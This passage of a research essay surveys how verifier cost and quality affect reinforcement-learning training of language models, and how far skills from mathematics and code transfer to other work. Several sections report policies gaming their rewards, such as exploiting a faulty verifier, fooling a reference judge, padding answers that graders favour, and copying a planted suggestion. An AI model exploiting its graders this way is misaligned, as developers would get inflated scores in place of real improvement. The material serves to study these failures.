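The several-kinds view predicted that tolerance would depend on whether the policy could exploit the errors, but whether it can do so depends on the policy as well as the task. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a small model that had already learned to follow instructions, the model never wrote "python" during training, so the faulty verifier did no harm.

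A verifier with a lower J can therefore be the safer choice. A strict program that rejects 40% of good answers and passes no bad ones has a J of 0.6, while a judge that passes 5% of bad answers and rejects no good ones has a J of 0.95. But if the bad answers that the judge passes share a feature that the policy can learn to produce, training with the strict program may result in a better model.

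## What a more expensive verifier buys

Better verdicts usually cost more because a developer pays for a larger judge, more reasoning per verdict or an expert's time. The gradient view predicts that this spending improves training wherever it makes verdicts more reliable, while the two-camp view predicts little improvement unless the spending makes the check exact.

### Twelve graders for the same questions

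Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from HealthBench, and the largest one also on legal and financial questions from PRBench, a similar benchmark for professional work. Every question had its own rubric, and a language model judged whether a response met each criterion. The researchers screened 52 models as judges, chose 12 and trained separate policies with them.

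Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then graded the finished policies on other questions. The researchers treated the models' verdicts as the reference, although all three agreed on only 81.5% of a sample of 454 criteria.

The table shows medical results for seven of the verifiers. The cost is for grading one set of responses during screening. Agreement is the share of verdicts on hard questions that matched the reference graders'. The mixed test adds easier questions.

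| Training verifier | Screening cost | Agreement | 8B policy, hard | 8B policy, mixed | 1.7B policy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no training) | | | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| GPT oss 20B | $0.005 | 81% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.018 | 79% | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.031 | 85% | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 8B | $0.032 | 77% | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT oss 120B | $0.078 | 82% | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.20 |
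| Gemini 3 flash | $0.091 | 81% | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Grok 4.20 | $0.187 | 78% | 0.32 | 0.46 | (no completed run) |

Grok 4.20 cost ten times as much as Gemma 4 26B, but the policy trained with it scored two points lower on the hard questions and one point higher on the mixed test. Across all three subjects, training with Gemma 4 26B came within 1.0 point of the best verifier on average and achieved 95% of the available improvement. Picking the cheapest verifier with at least 80% agreement, usually GPT oss 20B, came within 2.7 points and achieved 82%. On the mixed medical test, however, the verifier picked by this rule fell 6.2 points short of the best one and achieved only 46% of the available improvement.

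Very weak verifiers made some policies worse. LFM2 24B agreed with the reference graders on only about half of the hard medical verdicts. The 8B policy still improved a little when trained with it, but the 1.7B policy's score fell from 0.08 to 0.03, and by step 49 its responses had shrunk from about 800 tokens to one. Qwen3 8B made the policies of all three sizes worse despite its 77% agreement, and Plesner and colleagues could not explain why.

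A verifier's agreement with the reference graders is useful for ruling out bad verifiers but less useful for ranking the rest. On the financial questions, GPT oss 120B agreed with the graders 90% of the time, and the policy trained with it scored 0.38. Qwen3 Next 80B agreed 81% of the time, but the policy trained with it scored 0.45.

### The bill for one training run

A medical run took 100 steps, each with 120 questions and eight attempts per question, for a total of 96,000 rollouts. The researchers measured the cost of grading 1,000 responses with each grader. For comparison, the last row shows the cost of a hypothetical expert who earns $160 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each response.

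| Grader | Price per 1,000 responses | Bill for 96,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT oss 20B | $0.08 | $8 |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.45 | $43 |
| Gemma 4 31B | $0.77 | $74 |
| GPT-5.5 | $99.70 | $9,571 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $133.20 | $12,787 |
| Human expert (assumed) | $40,000 | $3.84 million |

The expert would need 24,000 hours, or about 12 years of full-time work. For a run as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, verifying all 5.3 million rollouts would cost about $2,400 with Gemma 4 26B and $709,000 with Claude Opus 4.6.

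Averaged over the three subjects, the two cheap choices cost 98.8% and 99.7% less than the reference graders. Most of the saving comes from the lower price per token. Claude Opus used 3.9 times as many tokens as Gemma 4 26B but cost 296 times as much, partly because it judged one criterion per call while the training verifiers judged up to three. A developer running Gemma 4 26B on its own hardware would need about 14 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, to grade the whole run.

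The researchers didn't train a policy with a reference grader because they considered it too expensive, which weakens the case for the saving. Nobody knows whether a policy trained with Claude Opus would have scored much higher. They also picked Gemma 4 26B after seeing the results, which biases the comparison in its favor. And they didn't repeat runs in a controlled way to measure how much scores vary by chance, so small gaps between verifiers may be noise.

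The reference graders could also share the training verifiers' weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a policy trained against judges that reason before answering learned to fool the stronger reference judge as well, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. In the legal and financial runs, responses grew from about 2,000 tokens to nearly the 5,000-token limit. The added text may be partly useful detail and partly padding that graders reward.

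### When a better judge made a large difference

Plesner and colleagues saw a much larger effect in their earlier study of Python exercises. They flipped rewards at random, and they also tried replacing the program that runs the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. They then used real tests to score the policy, Qwen3 8B, which had scored 0.487 before training.

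With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, even as the rewards the judge gave kept rising. With a 30-billion-parameter judge the score reached 0.871, and with real tests it reached 0.900. Both judges recognised more than 90% of passing results, but the smaller one more often predicted a pass for a test that failed. Only one training run used each judge, and the judges differ in more than accuracy, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the gap.

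Replacing the poor judge with the better one raised the peak by 17 points, and replacing the better judge with an exact check added only three more. The two-camp view predicts the reverse. The exact check also used the least computing of the three, since running a few short tests takes almost none. A verifier that uses more computing is therefore not always more reliable.

The medical and code results are compatible if improving the judge helps a lot at first and then the gains level off. The 4-billion-parameter code judge would then fall before that point, with LFM2 24B, and the larger code judge after it, with the verifiers that did well on HealthBench. Other comparisons mostly support this. *QUBRIC* (2026) trained policies with a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 235-billion-parameter judge and a frontier company's proprietary model, and reports comparable quality from all three. This partly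 makes up for the missing run with Claude Opus, although another language model graded the results.

The choice of judge mattered more in Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026). *Judging the Judges* trained the same 4-billion-parameter policy with each of five judges, using the same medical rubrics. The policy scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The highest score came from training with GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model, while training with a 235-billion-parameter judge led to a score of only 0.309. GPT-4o mini also graded the test, but the ranking stayed similar when a model from another company graded it.

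Using two judges helped Liu and colleagues only when they made use of the judges' disagreements. Averaging the two judges' scores gave a result of 0.307, worse than using the better judge alone. The researchers then took the roughly 5% of rollouts on which the judges disagreed most and gave each one the average reward of its group, so that its advantage was zero. This raised the result to 0.347. A different pair of judges, with more weight given to whichever was more confident, reached 0.364.

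The result depended heavily on the cutoff. On a smaller version of the test, setting aside 5% of rollouts raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but setting aside 2% lowered it to 0.273 and 14% to 0.251. Such erratic changes suggest that the scores are partly due to luck in individual training runs. On a set of science questions, with five training runs per method, the advantage over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

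### Getting more from a small judge

A small model may be able to recognise a good answer even when its written verdicts are poor. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to read the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and estimate whether a response met a criterion, without the model writing anything. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with GPT-4o's labels, the model's written verdicts scored 0.443 and the probe scored 0.835.

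Used as a verifier on science questions, the probe raised a policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much grading time as the probe. The probe shifts some of the work to preparation, because a stronger model first has to label examples for it.

A better judge can't make up for a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi cite a run with a strong medical judge in which graders who didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. In another experiment, rubrics written with reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. That 3.9-point difference is about as large as the spread between the five judges in *Judging the Judges*.

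### Mixing a free signal with paid checks

A developer can score every rollout with a cheap signal and check a random few with an expensive verifier. Wang (2026), in *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on arithmetic with a small language model. Each prompt included a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. Half of the cheap score came from a reward model and half from agreeing with the classmate, so the policy could score well by copying. A program that checked the answer stood in for the expensive verifier.

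With the free score alone, accuracy fell from an average peak of 82% to 32%, as the policy learned to copy almost every suggestion. In two of the three runs, the policy was never more accurate than it had been before training. When the true verdict replaced the free score for the 5% of responses that were checked, accuracy still ended at 32%, because the free score decided the other 95% of rewards.

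The remedy that worked makes each check count for the responses that went unchecked. If *f* is the free score, *y* is the true verdict and *ρ* is the share of responses checked at random, the reward is

f + (y − f)/ρ

for a checked response and *f* for any other. Suppose a wrong answer copied from the classmate has a free score of 0.6, a right answer that ignores the classmate has 0.4, and the developer checks 5% of responses:

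| | Wrong, copied | Right, not copied |
|---|---|---|
| Reward if unchecked | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Corrected reward if checked | −11.4 | +12.4 |
| Average with the correction | 0 | 1 |
| Average with simple substitution | 0.57 | 0.43 |

The correction makes the average reward equal the true verdict, however misleading the free score is, while simple substitution still rewards the wrong answer more than the right one.

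In Wang's experiment, the best-performing versions of this correction reached 98% accuracy with about 1,300 checks, matching the accuracy from checking all 25,600 responses. Building the reward model took another 4,096 checks, so the total was closer to a fifth of 25,600 than a twentieth. Training on only the checked responses, without the reward model's score, reached 97.5%, but more slowly. The score therefore mainly sped up training, because a score closer to the truth needs smaller corrections and makes the rewards less erratic.

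This may also explain why Egashira and colleagues needed a perfect verifier at every other step to prevent the "python" collapse. They alternated between the two verifiers without giving the perfect verifier's verdicts extra weight.

Checking 5% of the 96,000 medical rollouts would take 4,800 expert verdicts, which at $40 each is $192,000, instead of $3.84 million for all of them. But the correction is only as accurate as the experts' verdicts, and two doctors may disagree about a response. The experiment was also small, with a model of half a billion parameters and three runs per method.

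### What it costs to build a task

Grading prices don't include the cost of preparing the tasks. The medical runs used 3,600 questions that already had rubrics. If an expert paid $160 an hour had spent an hour writing each rubric, the full set would have cost $576,000, or $6 per rollout in a single run. Even grading with Claude Opus would cost only about 2% as much. Later runs can reuse the rubrics, but for a new subject, preparation could easily cost more than grading.

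Tasks for agents take more preparation still. In *UI-Mate*, Tencent's Hy Frontier Team (2026) trained models to operate ordinary computer programs by looking at the screen. Each training task needs an instruction, a computer with the right files and settings, and a checker that inspects the final state. Building these by hand is laborious because the parts have to match. If the instruction asks for a sorted spreadsheet, the file must exist and be unsorted, and the checker must accept every reasonable way of sorting it.

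The team automated the work by dividing it between language-model agents. One builds the starting state and an example of the finished task. Another writes the checker from the task's specification, without seeing how the first produced its example. The system keeps a task only if the checker gives 0 to the starting state and 1 to the finished example.

That test misses many faults, since a checker can accept the one correct example and still reject other correct results. In a language model's audit of checkers that had passed, about 18% still didn't match their instructions. The most common fault was matching too strictly, followed by conditions that tested nothing meaningful and checks on the wrong object. The system therefore also tries each checker on a plausible but wrong result and on a correct result reached differently. It sends faulty tasks for repair because discarding them would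 lose many of the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to have faulty checkers.

Realistic tasks also make attempts longer. For office work, real files were about six times as large as model-generated ones, and attempts that used them took 58 steps on average instead of 39. The trained 27-billion-parameter model scored 77.0% on OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, compared with 52.5% for the model it started from. Some of that gain came from imitating recorded examples, so the automated checkers' contribution can't be isolated, and *UI-Mate* gives no price per task, so their savings can't be calculated either.

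### The shape of the curve so far

For small policies and rubric-graded questions, training results improve steeply as verifiers go from nearly useless to moderately reliable, then change little over a tenfold range of prices. A smooth curve with diminishing returns fits the view that tasks differ by degree of verification cost, but exceptions such as Qwen3 8B show that neither a verifier's price nor its agreement determines how well training with it works.

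The flat part may not stay flat for stronger policies, because their mistakes are subtler and harder for a verifier to catch. The medical runs were also less than 2% as long as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so the policies had less time to learn to exploit the verifier's errors.

There is almost no data on the most expensive kinds of verification. Based on its screening cost, Grok 4.20 would cost roughly $5 per 1,000 responses, and no completed run in the medical study used a more expensive grader. None of these experiments had human experts grade every rollout or compared the value of a quick verdict with that of a better one that arrives months later. They also held the rubrics fixed or had a right answer to check against, so they provide little evidence on whether more spending helps when competent people disagree about what a good answer is.

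## Whether training on cheap checks improves work that is costly to check

A developer who can't afford a trustworthy verifier for legal briefs can train a model on mathematics and hope that its briefs improve too. If skill in mathematics and code carried over fully to other work, the difficulty of verifying that work would hardly matter, but if none carried over, every kind of work would need its own verifier. How far such skill carries over is the second of Toner's two questions about AI progress.

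To measure transfer, a researcher can train two copies of a model, one on the task of interest and one on something else, and compare how much each improves on that task:

transfer = gain from training on something else / gain from training on the task itself

If training on conversation raises a conversation score by 20 points and training on mathematics raises it by 5, transfer from mathematics is 25%. A negative figure means the mathematics training lowered the conversation score.

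### Mathematics and conversation compared

RLVR and RLHF are hard to compare because they usually differ in both the prompts and the reward. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward separately. Their main runs started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained as an assistant. Every run used the same optimiser, 5,000 prompts and about 61,000 rollouts. The reward model had no access to reference answers.

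| Test | Before training | Mathematics, answer checker | Chat, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (harder requests) | 26.5 | 64.2 | 79.4 |

In the two conversation tests, a language model compares each of the policy's responses with one from an older version of GPT-4, and the score reflects how often it picks the policy's response.

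Mathematics training raised the conversation scores, with transfer of 45% on AlpacaEval and 71% on Arena-Hard, but by much less than chat training did. More questions with reference answers might not have helped. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained on 230,000 such questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval and 65.0 on Arena-Hard.

Changing only the reward did not close the gap either. When a reward model scored solutions to the same mathematics problems, the AlpacaEval score was 34.3. It was 47.8 when the reward model scored answers to questions from many subjects, and 35.1 when a verifier scored answers to those questions. This is probably because a reward model can encourage tact or clear organisation only where responses differ in those qualities, and solutions to a competition problem differ mainly in whether they are correct.

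In the other direction, chat training achieved 93% of the improvement on MATH-500, although only 4.4% of its prompts were about mathematics or statistics. Much of the gain probably came from ability that the base model already had, since a separate run of only four updates on chat prompts raised the score to 77.2. The reward model may also partly recognise correct reasoning. Yin and colleagues attribute the gain to better reasoning because few of the base model's errors were formatting errors. However, they counted responses that got stuck repeating a phrase as reasoning errors, so part of the improvement may just come from the policy getting stuck less often.

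On the harder AIME problems, chat training achieved 61% of the improvement that mathematics training did, and both scores stayed low, at 11.7% for chat and 14.3% for mathematics. The runs used about 1% as many rollouts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, so we can't tell from them whether chat training would keep up with mathematics training in longer runs.

The conversation scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their usual judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, chat training still scored higher than mathematics training, but its lead fell from 31.3 to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard. A judge and a reward model can both give higher scores to the same style of writing, and the study had no human graders to correct for that.

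### Why the starting model matters

Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained as an assistant, and transfer almost disappeared.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) found even less transfer from mathematics to conversation. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 6,000 examples to plan its responses. They then trained separate copies with 120 updates of reinforcement learning on mathematics, chat, or an equal mixture of the two. The table shows the transfer in both studies. WildBench is another conversation test, scored from −100 to 100.

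| Starting model | Test | Gain from mathematics | Gain from chat | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | +25.6 | +56.9 | 45% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Arena-Hard | +37.7 | +52.9 | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | AlpacaEval 2 | +21.4 | +49.4 | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Arena-Hard | +23.4 | +39.5 | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | +2.5 | +14.3 | 17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | +1.2 | +19.9 | 6% |
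| Llama-3.1-8B, after examples | AlpacaEval 2 | −1.2 | +22.6 | −5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after examples | WildBench | −0.2 | +39.7 | −1% |

The simplest explanation is that a base model has to learn how to answer a request at all, and mathematics training can teach it that. A model that already answers properly gains nothing from being taught this. Before mathematics training, 25.6% of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses on Arena-Hard hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% afterward. For comparison, Bhaskar and colleagues tested a model whose developers had applied reinforcement learning on mathematics directly to the base model Qwen2.5-7B. It fits the same pattern, with an AlpacaEval score of 35.4, compared with 4.5 for the base model.

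The explanation is uncertain because all the high-transfer models are Qwen and all the low-transfer models are Llama. But companies usually do long reinforcement learning on models that can already follow instructions, so the lower figures are probably a better guide to how further mathematics training would affect conversation.

Developers can combine the two kinds of training. The equal mixture achieved 88% of the MATH-500 gain from mathematics alone, and 88% of the WildBench gain but only 41% of the AlpacaEval gain from chat alone. Order matters when one kind of training follows the other. When Yin and colleagues trained on mathematics first and chat second, MATH-500 rose to 83.2 and Arena-Hard to 80.3, both higher than either kind of training achieved alone. When they trained on chat first, the later mathematics training lowered the AlpacaEval score from 61.2 to 52.2.

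### Transfer between tasks that both have checks

Low transfer from mathematics to conversation might be due to how different the two kinds of work are, rather than to how hard each is to verify. We can separate these explanations by looking at transfer between tasks that a computer can check.

Training on one kind of task sometimes greatly improves a model's performance on another. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes training a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The training included no mathematics, but the share of problems on a hard Olympiad-style test that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. *REASONING GYM* (2025) reports that a model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it did poorly at the games.

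*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares five kinds of task more systematically. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 14 million worked examples, then used reinforcement learning to train each of five copies on a different kind of automatically checked task. GPQA tests graduate-level science, IFEval tests whether responses follow instructions such as a word limit, and BFCL tests whether a model can use software tools.

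| Trained on | AIME 2024 | GPQA | IFEval | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before reinforcement learning) | 56.0 | 42.7 | 79.5 | 50.1 |
| Mathematics | 77.7 | 58.5 | 80.6 | 50.3 |
| Code | 61.6 | 46.6 | 78.7 | 50.6 |
| Science | 64.7 | 53.8 | 78.9 | 49.6 |
| Following instructions | 67.8 | 49.6 | 90.9 | 50.6 |
| Using tools | 57.6 | 46.1 | 81.3 | 59.1 |

Mathematics training improved the science score more than science training did, perhaps because the science questions involve a lot of calculation. But its transfer was only 10% to following instructions and 3% to using tools, about as low as the Llama models' transfer to conversation. The researchers suggest that the other four kinds of training didn't help with tools because their rollouts contained no tool calls or multi-turn exchanges. But a copy of the model trained on all five kinds of task scored 60.7 on tool use, slightly more than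 the copy trained on tools alone.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *Breaking Barriers*. They trained separate copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code and knowledge-based subjects, using 40,000 problems for each. Training on mathematics improved results on code, and vice versa, but neither helped with questions on law, finance and medicine. Those questions came from benchmarks with answer keys, so a lack of right answers can't explain the failure.

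These results are evidence against the idea that difficulty of verification itself blocks transfer, which seems to depend more on whether two tasks involve similar work. They are also evidence against the several-kinds view's prediction that skill should carry over wherever a right answer exists. The problem is no smaller for developers, though, because if mathematics training barely improves tool use, there is little reason to expect it to improve legal briefs, which are at least as different from mathematics.

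### When training makes other work worse

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they started from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87% in the areas each model was trained on and fell by 3.19% elsewhere. The models differed in many ways, so the averages can't show what caused the declines.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, 2026) ran a more controlled test on larger models. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, which had already been trained as an assistant, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Each run used about 1.6 million rollouts, more than 25 times as many as a run by Yin and colleagues.

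| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Using tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Knowing when to refuse (WildGuardTest) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

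The two models' performance changed in opposite directions on planning, science and tool use after training on the same data. Both got worse at following instructions and at recognising which requests to refuse. So a developer can't assume that mathematics training will leave a model's other behaviour unchanged, or that a result from one model will hold for another.

Cheng and colleagues explain this by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out. In their mathematical model, training on one set of problems favours the strategies that worked there. On a new problem, the policy drops the other strategies and keeps the original relative probabilities of the favoured ones. Suppose the policy originally chooses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and mathematics training favours A and B. After training, it chooses A with probability 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% and B with probability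 0.3/0.8 = 37.5%. It gets better at tasks that need B but can no longer do tasks that need C. This result describes an idealised limit, so real training would not eliminate strategies so completely.

Their measurements partly support the idea. They had a language model sort responses to 240 questions by strategy. Over 16 attempts at each question, the base Qwen model used an average of 3.24 strategies and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts. Training may have taught the model those strategies, or they may have been rare before and training just made them more common.

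Training models to imitate worked solutions did more damage than reinforcement learning. When Cheng and colleagues trained Gemma on 40,000 worked solutions, its instruction-following score fell from 69.3 to 23.9. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compares more than 20 published reasoning models and also finds that skills transferred better from reinforcement learning than from imitation.

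### Whether training makes a model a better checker

The gradient view's account of how training spreads outwards depends on one particular kind of transfer, from solving problems to judging answers.

*To Mix or To Merge* tests a closely related question by asking each model whether its own answers were right on four kinds of task. When the models saw only the final answer, their average judging score rose from 71.8 before reinforcement learning to between 73.9 and 77.4 after training on a single kind of task. When they saw the whole reasoning, the score started at 83.3 and fell to 77.0 after mathematics training and 77.5 after code training. It rose only after training with tools, to 91.1. The researchers think this is because using tools forces a model to keep checking the results of its earlier steps.

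The model trained on everything at once solved problems well, but its score for judging complete reasoning fell to 58.1. Its judging score on the instruction test was only 27.5. The model had followed the instructions about 94% of the time, so if the score is the share of correct verdicts, it must have rejected most of its own responses that followed the instructions.

The gains from seeing only the final answer are also less impressive because a judge that approves every answer scores well when most answers are right. After training on instructions, for example, the model followed them 90.9% of the time but scored 87.4 as a judge, so approving every response would probably have scored higher.

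This is evidence that good solvers don't automatically become good checkers. It doesn't rule out training a checker directly, as DeepSeek did for proofs, or using a model that is good at coding to write tests.

### Guesses about the size of the spillover

In an online debate about AI's progress in 2025, one writer guessed that less than 10% of the improvement on verified tasks transfers to unverified ones. Others disagreed strongly, pointing out that recent models were much better at explaining a scientific paper or suggesting follow-up experiments, and that Anthropic's Claude had improved at Pokémon games, reportedly without training on them. The first writer replied that outsiders don't know which tasks companies train on, and suspected that companies optimise for any test that gets a lot of attention.

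The debaters agreed more about what might carry over to other work. Training on code can teach a model to read the documentation before it starts, test its work and write notes that won't confuse it later. Training on mathematics can teach it to backtrack when an approach fails. These habits are useful in many kinds of work, unlike a trick for organising a program.

Another participant asked whether there is a "generalization barrier" between tasks that are easy and hard to verify, and suggested measuring it by how much extra training data is needed. He guessed that for closely related tasks, such as solving Olympiad problems and saying which of two proofs is clearer, training on the first would take three to ten times as many examples to improve the second as training on the second directly. If gains grew in proportion to the number of examples, a factor of ten would mean 10% transfer, that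 is, a tenth of the gain from the same number of direct examples. Gains usually slow down as training continues, so the figure would normally be higher.

The controlled studies support the sceptic's guess for conversation if the model is already an assistant, since three of the four Llama results are below 10%. For base models the guess is far too low. Yin and colleagues' results also suggest that extra data may not make up for the difference between tasks as unlike as mathematics and conversation. Their base model scored 34.8 on AlpacaEval after training on 1,000 chat prompts, higher than after training on 5,000 mathematics problems and higher than General-Reasoner-4B scored after training on 230,000 questions.

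### An experiment that could decide

The largest model trained in these controlled runs had 14 billion parameters, and no experts compared a model's hard-to-verify work before and after mathematics training. A better experiment would start with a much larger model that already follows instructions. It would also need a complete record of the model's training data, so in practice an AI company would have to run the experiment or take part.

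The main difficulty is to separate how hard a task is to verify from how different it is from mathematics. Law offers a way to do this, because exam questions with an answer key and legal briefs draw on much of the same knowledge, but only the briefs need a lawyer to grade them. The researchers could train four copies of the model with equal computing power:

1. one on mathematics and code
2. one on legal exam questions
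3. one on briefs, using rubrics that lawyers have written
4. one rewarded only for answering in the required format, to show how much improvement any training would produce

Lawyers would then compare each copy's briefs with the original model's, without knowing which model wrote which. With 500 pairs, three lawyers per pair and half an hour per comparison at $160 an hour, the comparisons would cost $120,000 per copy.

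If training gains don't carry over to tasks that are hard to verify, the first two copies should do better on the exam but write briefs no better than the fourth copy's. If similarity between tasks matters more than ease of verification, the copy trained on exam questions should write better briefs, while the copy trained on mathematics should improve little on either the exam or the briefs. Repeating the experiment with models of several sizes would show whether transfer from mathematics grows as models get larger, which we can't learn from the small-model results.

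## Whether AI progress follows verification cost

AI companies train their released models on many kinds of work at once, and at a far larger scale than any controlled experiment. If ability declines as verification cost rises, these models' performance should show the decline, but its cause is harder to identify without a controlled comparison.

### A factor of 20 instead of four

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, rates a model by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that he had expected models' time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas as on METR's tasks. It now seemed to be about 20 times as long, and he thought a factor of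 well over 100 was plausible.

He estimated that the horizon on METR's tasks doubled roughly every 3.5 months in 2025. At that rate, a factor of four is a lead of seven months, and a factor of 20 is a lead of about 15 months.

Greenblatt thought that publicly available models, given about the same budget as a person, could succeed half the time on easy-to-verify tasks that would take the person somewhere between a month and several years. The tasks would have to be much shorter for the models to succeed nine times in ten.

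Part of his evidence came from giving a model two software projects, each of which would take one person 3 to 30 years. The model completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, although the code was low quality. He also asked it to improve something in AI research that was already well optimised. Progress on that task was just as easy to verify, but the model achieved only what a strong professional would do in a few days to a little over a week, mostly because it was bad at finding and choosing ideas.

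These are one researcher's tentative estimates, and nobody else can repeat them because he didn't name the projects. But later reports fit them. In June 2026 Anthropic relayed an account from the payments company Stripe that Claude Fable 5 took a day to change a program with 50 million lines of code. Stripe estimated that a team would have needed more than two months to do this by hand.

### When a model can check its own work

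Greenblatt sorts tasks into three levels by how hard they are to check. At the easiest level, the model can easily check its own work. At the middle level, developers can check the answers for training or testing, but the model can't easily check them itself. At the hardest level, checking is difficult for everyone. He judges that models' ability drops much more between the easiest and middle levels than between the middle and hardest.

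Other estimates in his post are consistent with this. He thought the time horizon on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies was only two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. If METR's tasks mostly belong to the middle level, the time horizon falls by a factor of 20 when the model can no longer check its own work, and by another factor of two or three on ordinary company work.

His explanation is that a model can write a set of tests and then spend a very long time using them to improve its program. It still makes bad decisions, but it can recover because the tests expose many of them. Checks that take little time or effort are therefore useful both to developers, as rewards in training, and to the model while it works. Kim's essay also distinguishes these two uses.

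Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, worked with METR to develop MirrorCode, a benchmark in which the model can always check its own work. The model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its code. It receives the documentation and a working copy, so it can try any input and compare the two programs' outputs. In early tests, models rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, a task that one of the benchmark's developers guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks. The models also made progress on programs of around 100,000 lines but didn't finish the hardest ones.

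A simple calculation shows why self-checking matters so much for long tasks. Suppose a project has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Whenever its check finds a mistake, it tries the step again, up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent and the check never rejects correct work, the results are:

| Share of mistakes the check catches | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
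|---|---|
| None | 0.6% |
| Half | 7% |
| 90% | 59% |
| All | 99% |

The model is equally skilled in every row. The check would raise the success rate of a single step only from 95% to almost 100%, but the success of a 100-step project depends on it.

This kind of drop is a problem for a single scale of verification cost. A developer with an answer key or a set of tests has the same verification cost whether or not the model can see them. On Greenblatt's account, ability falls steeply between the easiest and middle levels even though the developer's cost hasn't changed, so the fall appears as a sudden step on that scale. A defender of the gradient view could add a second cost, that of letting the model check its work as it goes. The table suggests that success would then rise continuously, though very steeply. The drop's location doesn't fit the two-camp view either, because exact checks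 can exist on both sides of it.

### Tasks that are easy to divide

A reader who replied to Greenblatt pointed out that many of his examples are also easy to split up and delegate. Someone rebuilding an existing program can pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing piece and run the other tests to check that nothing broke. A large team could finish the program this way even if each member worked on it for only a few days and knew little about the rest of it. Finding security flaws can also be split up, because different people can look in different places.

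The reader therefore suggested measuring a time horizon by how long each person on a team of unlimited size would have to work on the project for the team to match the model. By that measure, the models' horizon on these tasks might be a few days or a week, rather than months or a year. Training on tasks that are easy to check would then explain less of the gap, and models should do less well on large tasks that are hard to delegate, even if those tasks have good checks. The reader also expected such a team to make many mistakes wherever tests were missing and to write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly how AI-built programs turn out.

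Greenblatt broadly agreed, and thought a horizon of a few days was reasonably likely on this definition. But he had assumed a limited budget, between 1% and 100% of what people would cost, rather than unlimited labour. He also argued that a model with a one-week horizon by this measure could speed up AI research considerably, if the research could be divided.

The two explanations are hard to separate because good tests help make delegation possible. A newcomer can safely change an unfamiliar program only if something shows what the change broke. Mathematics could help distinguish the two explanations, since Lean can check a proof that depends on a single idea that a team couldn't divide up. Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis suggests that models can contribute to such work too, but writing 17 million lines of Lean also took a lot of work that a team could share.

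### Code that passes its tests but isn't good enough

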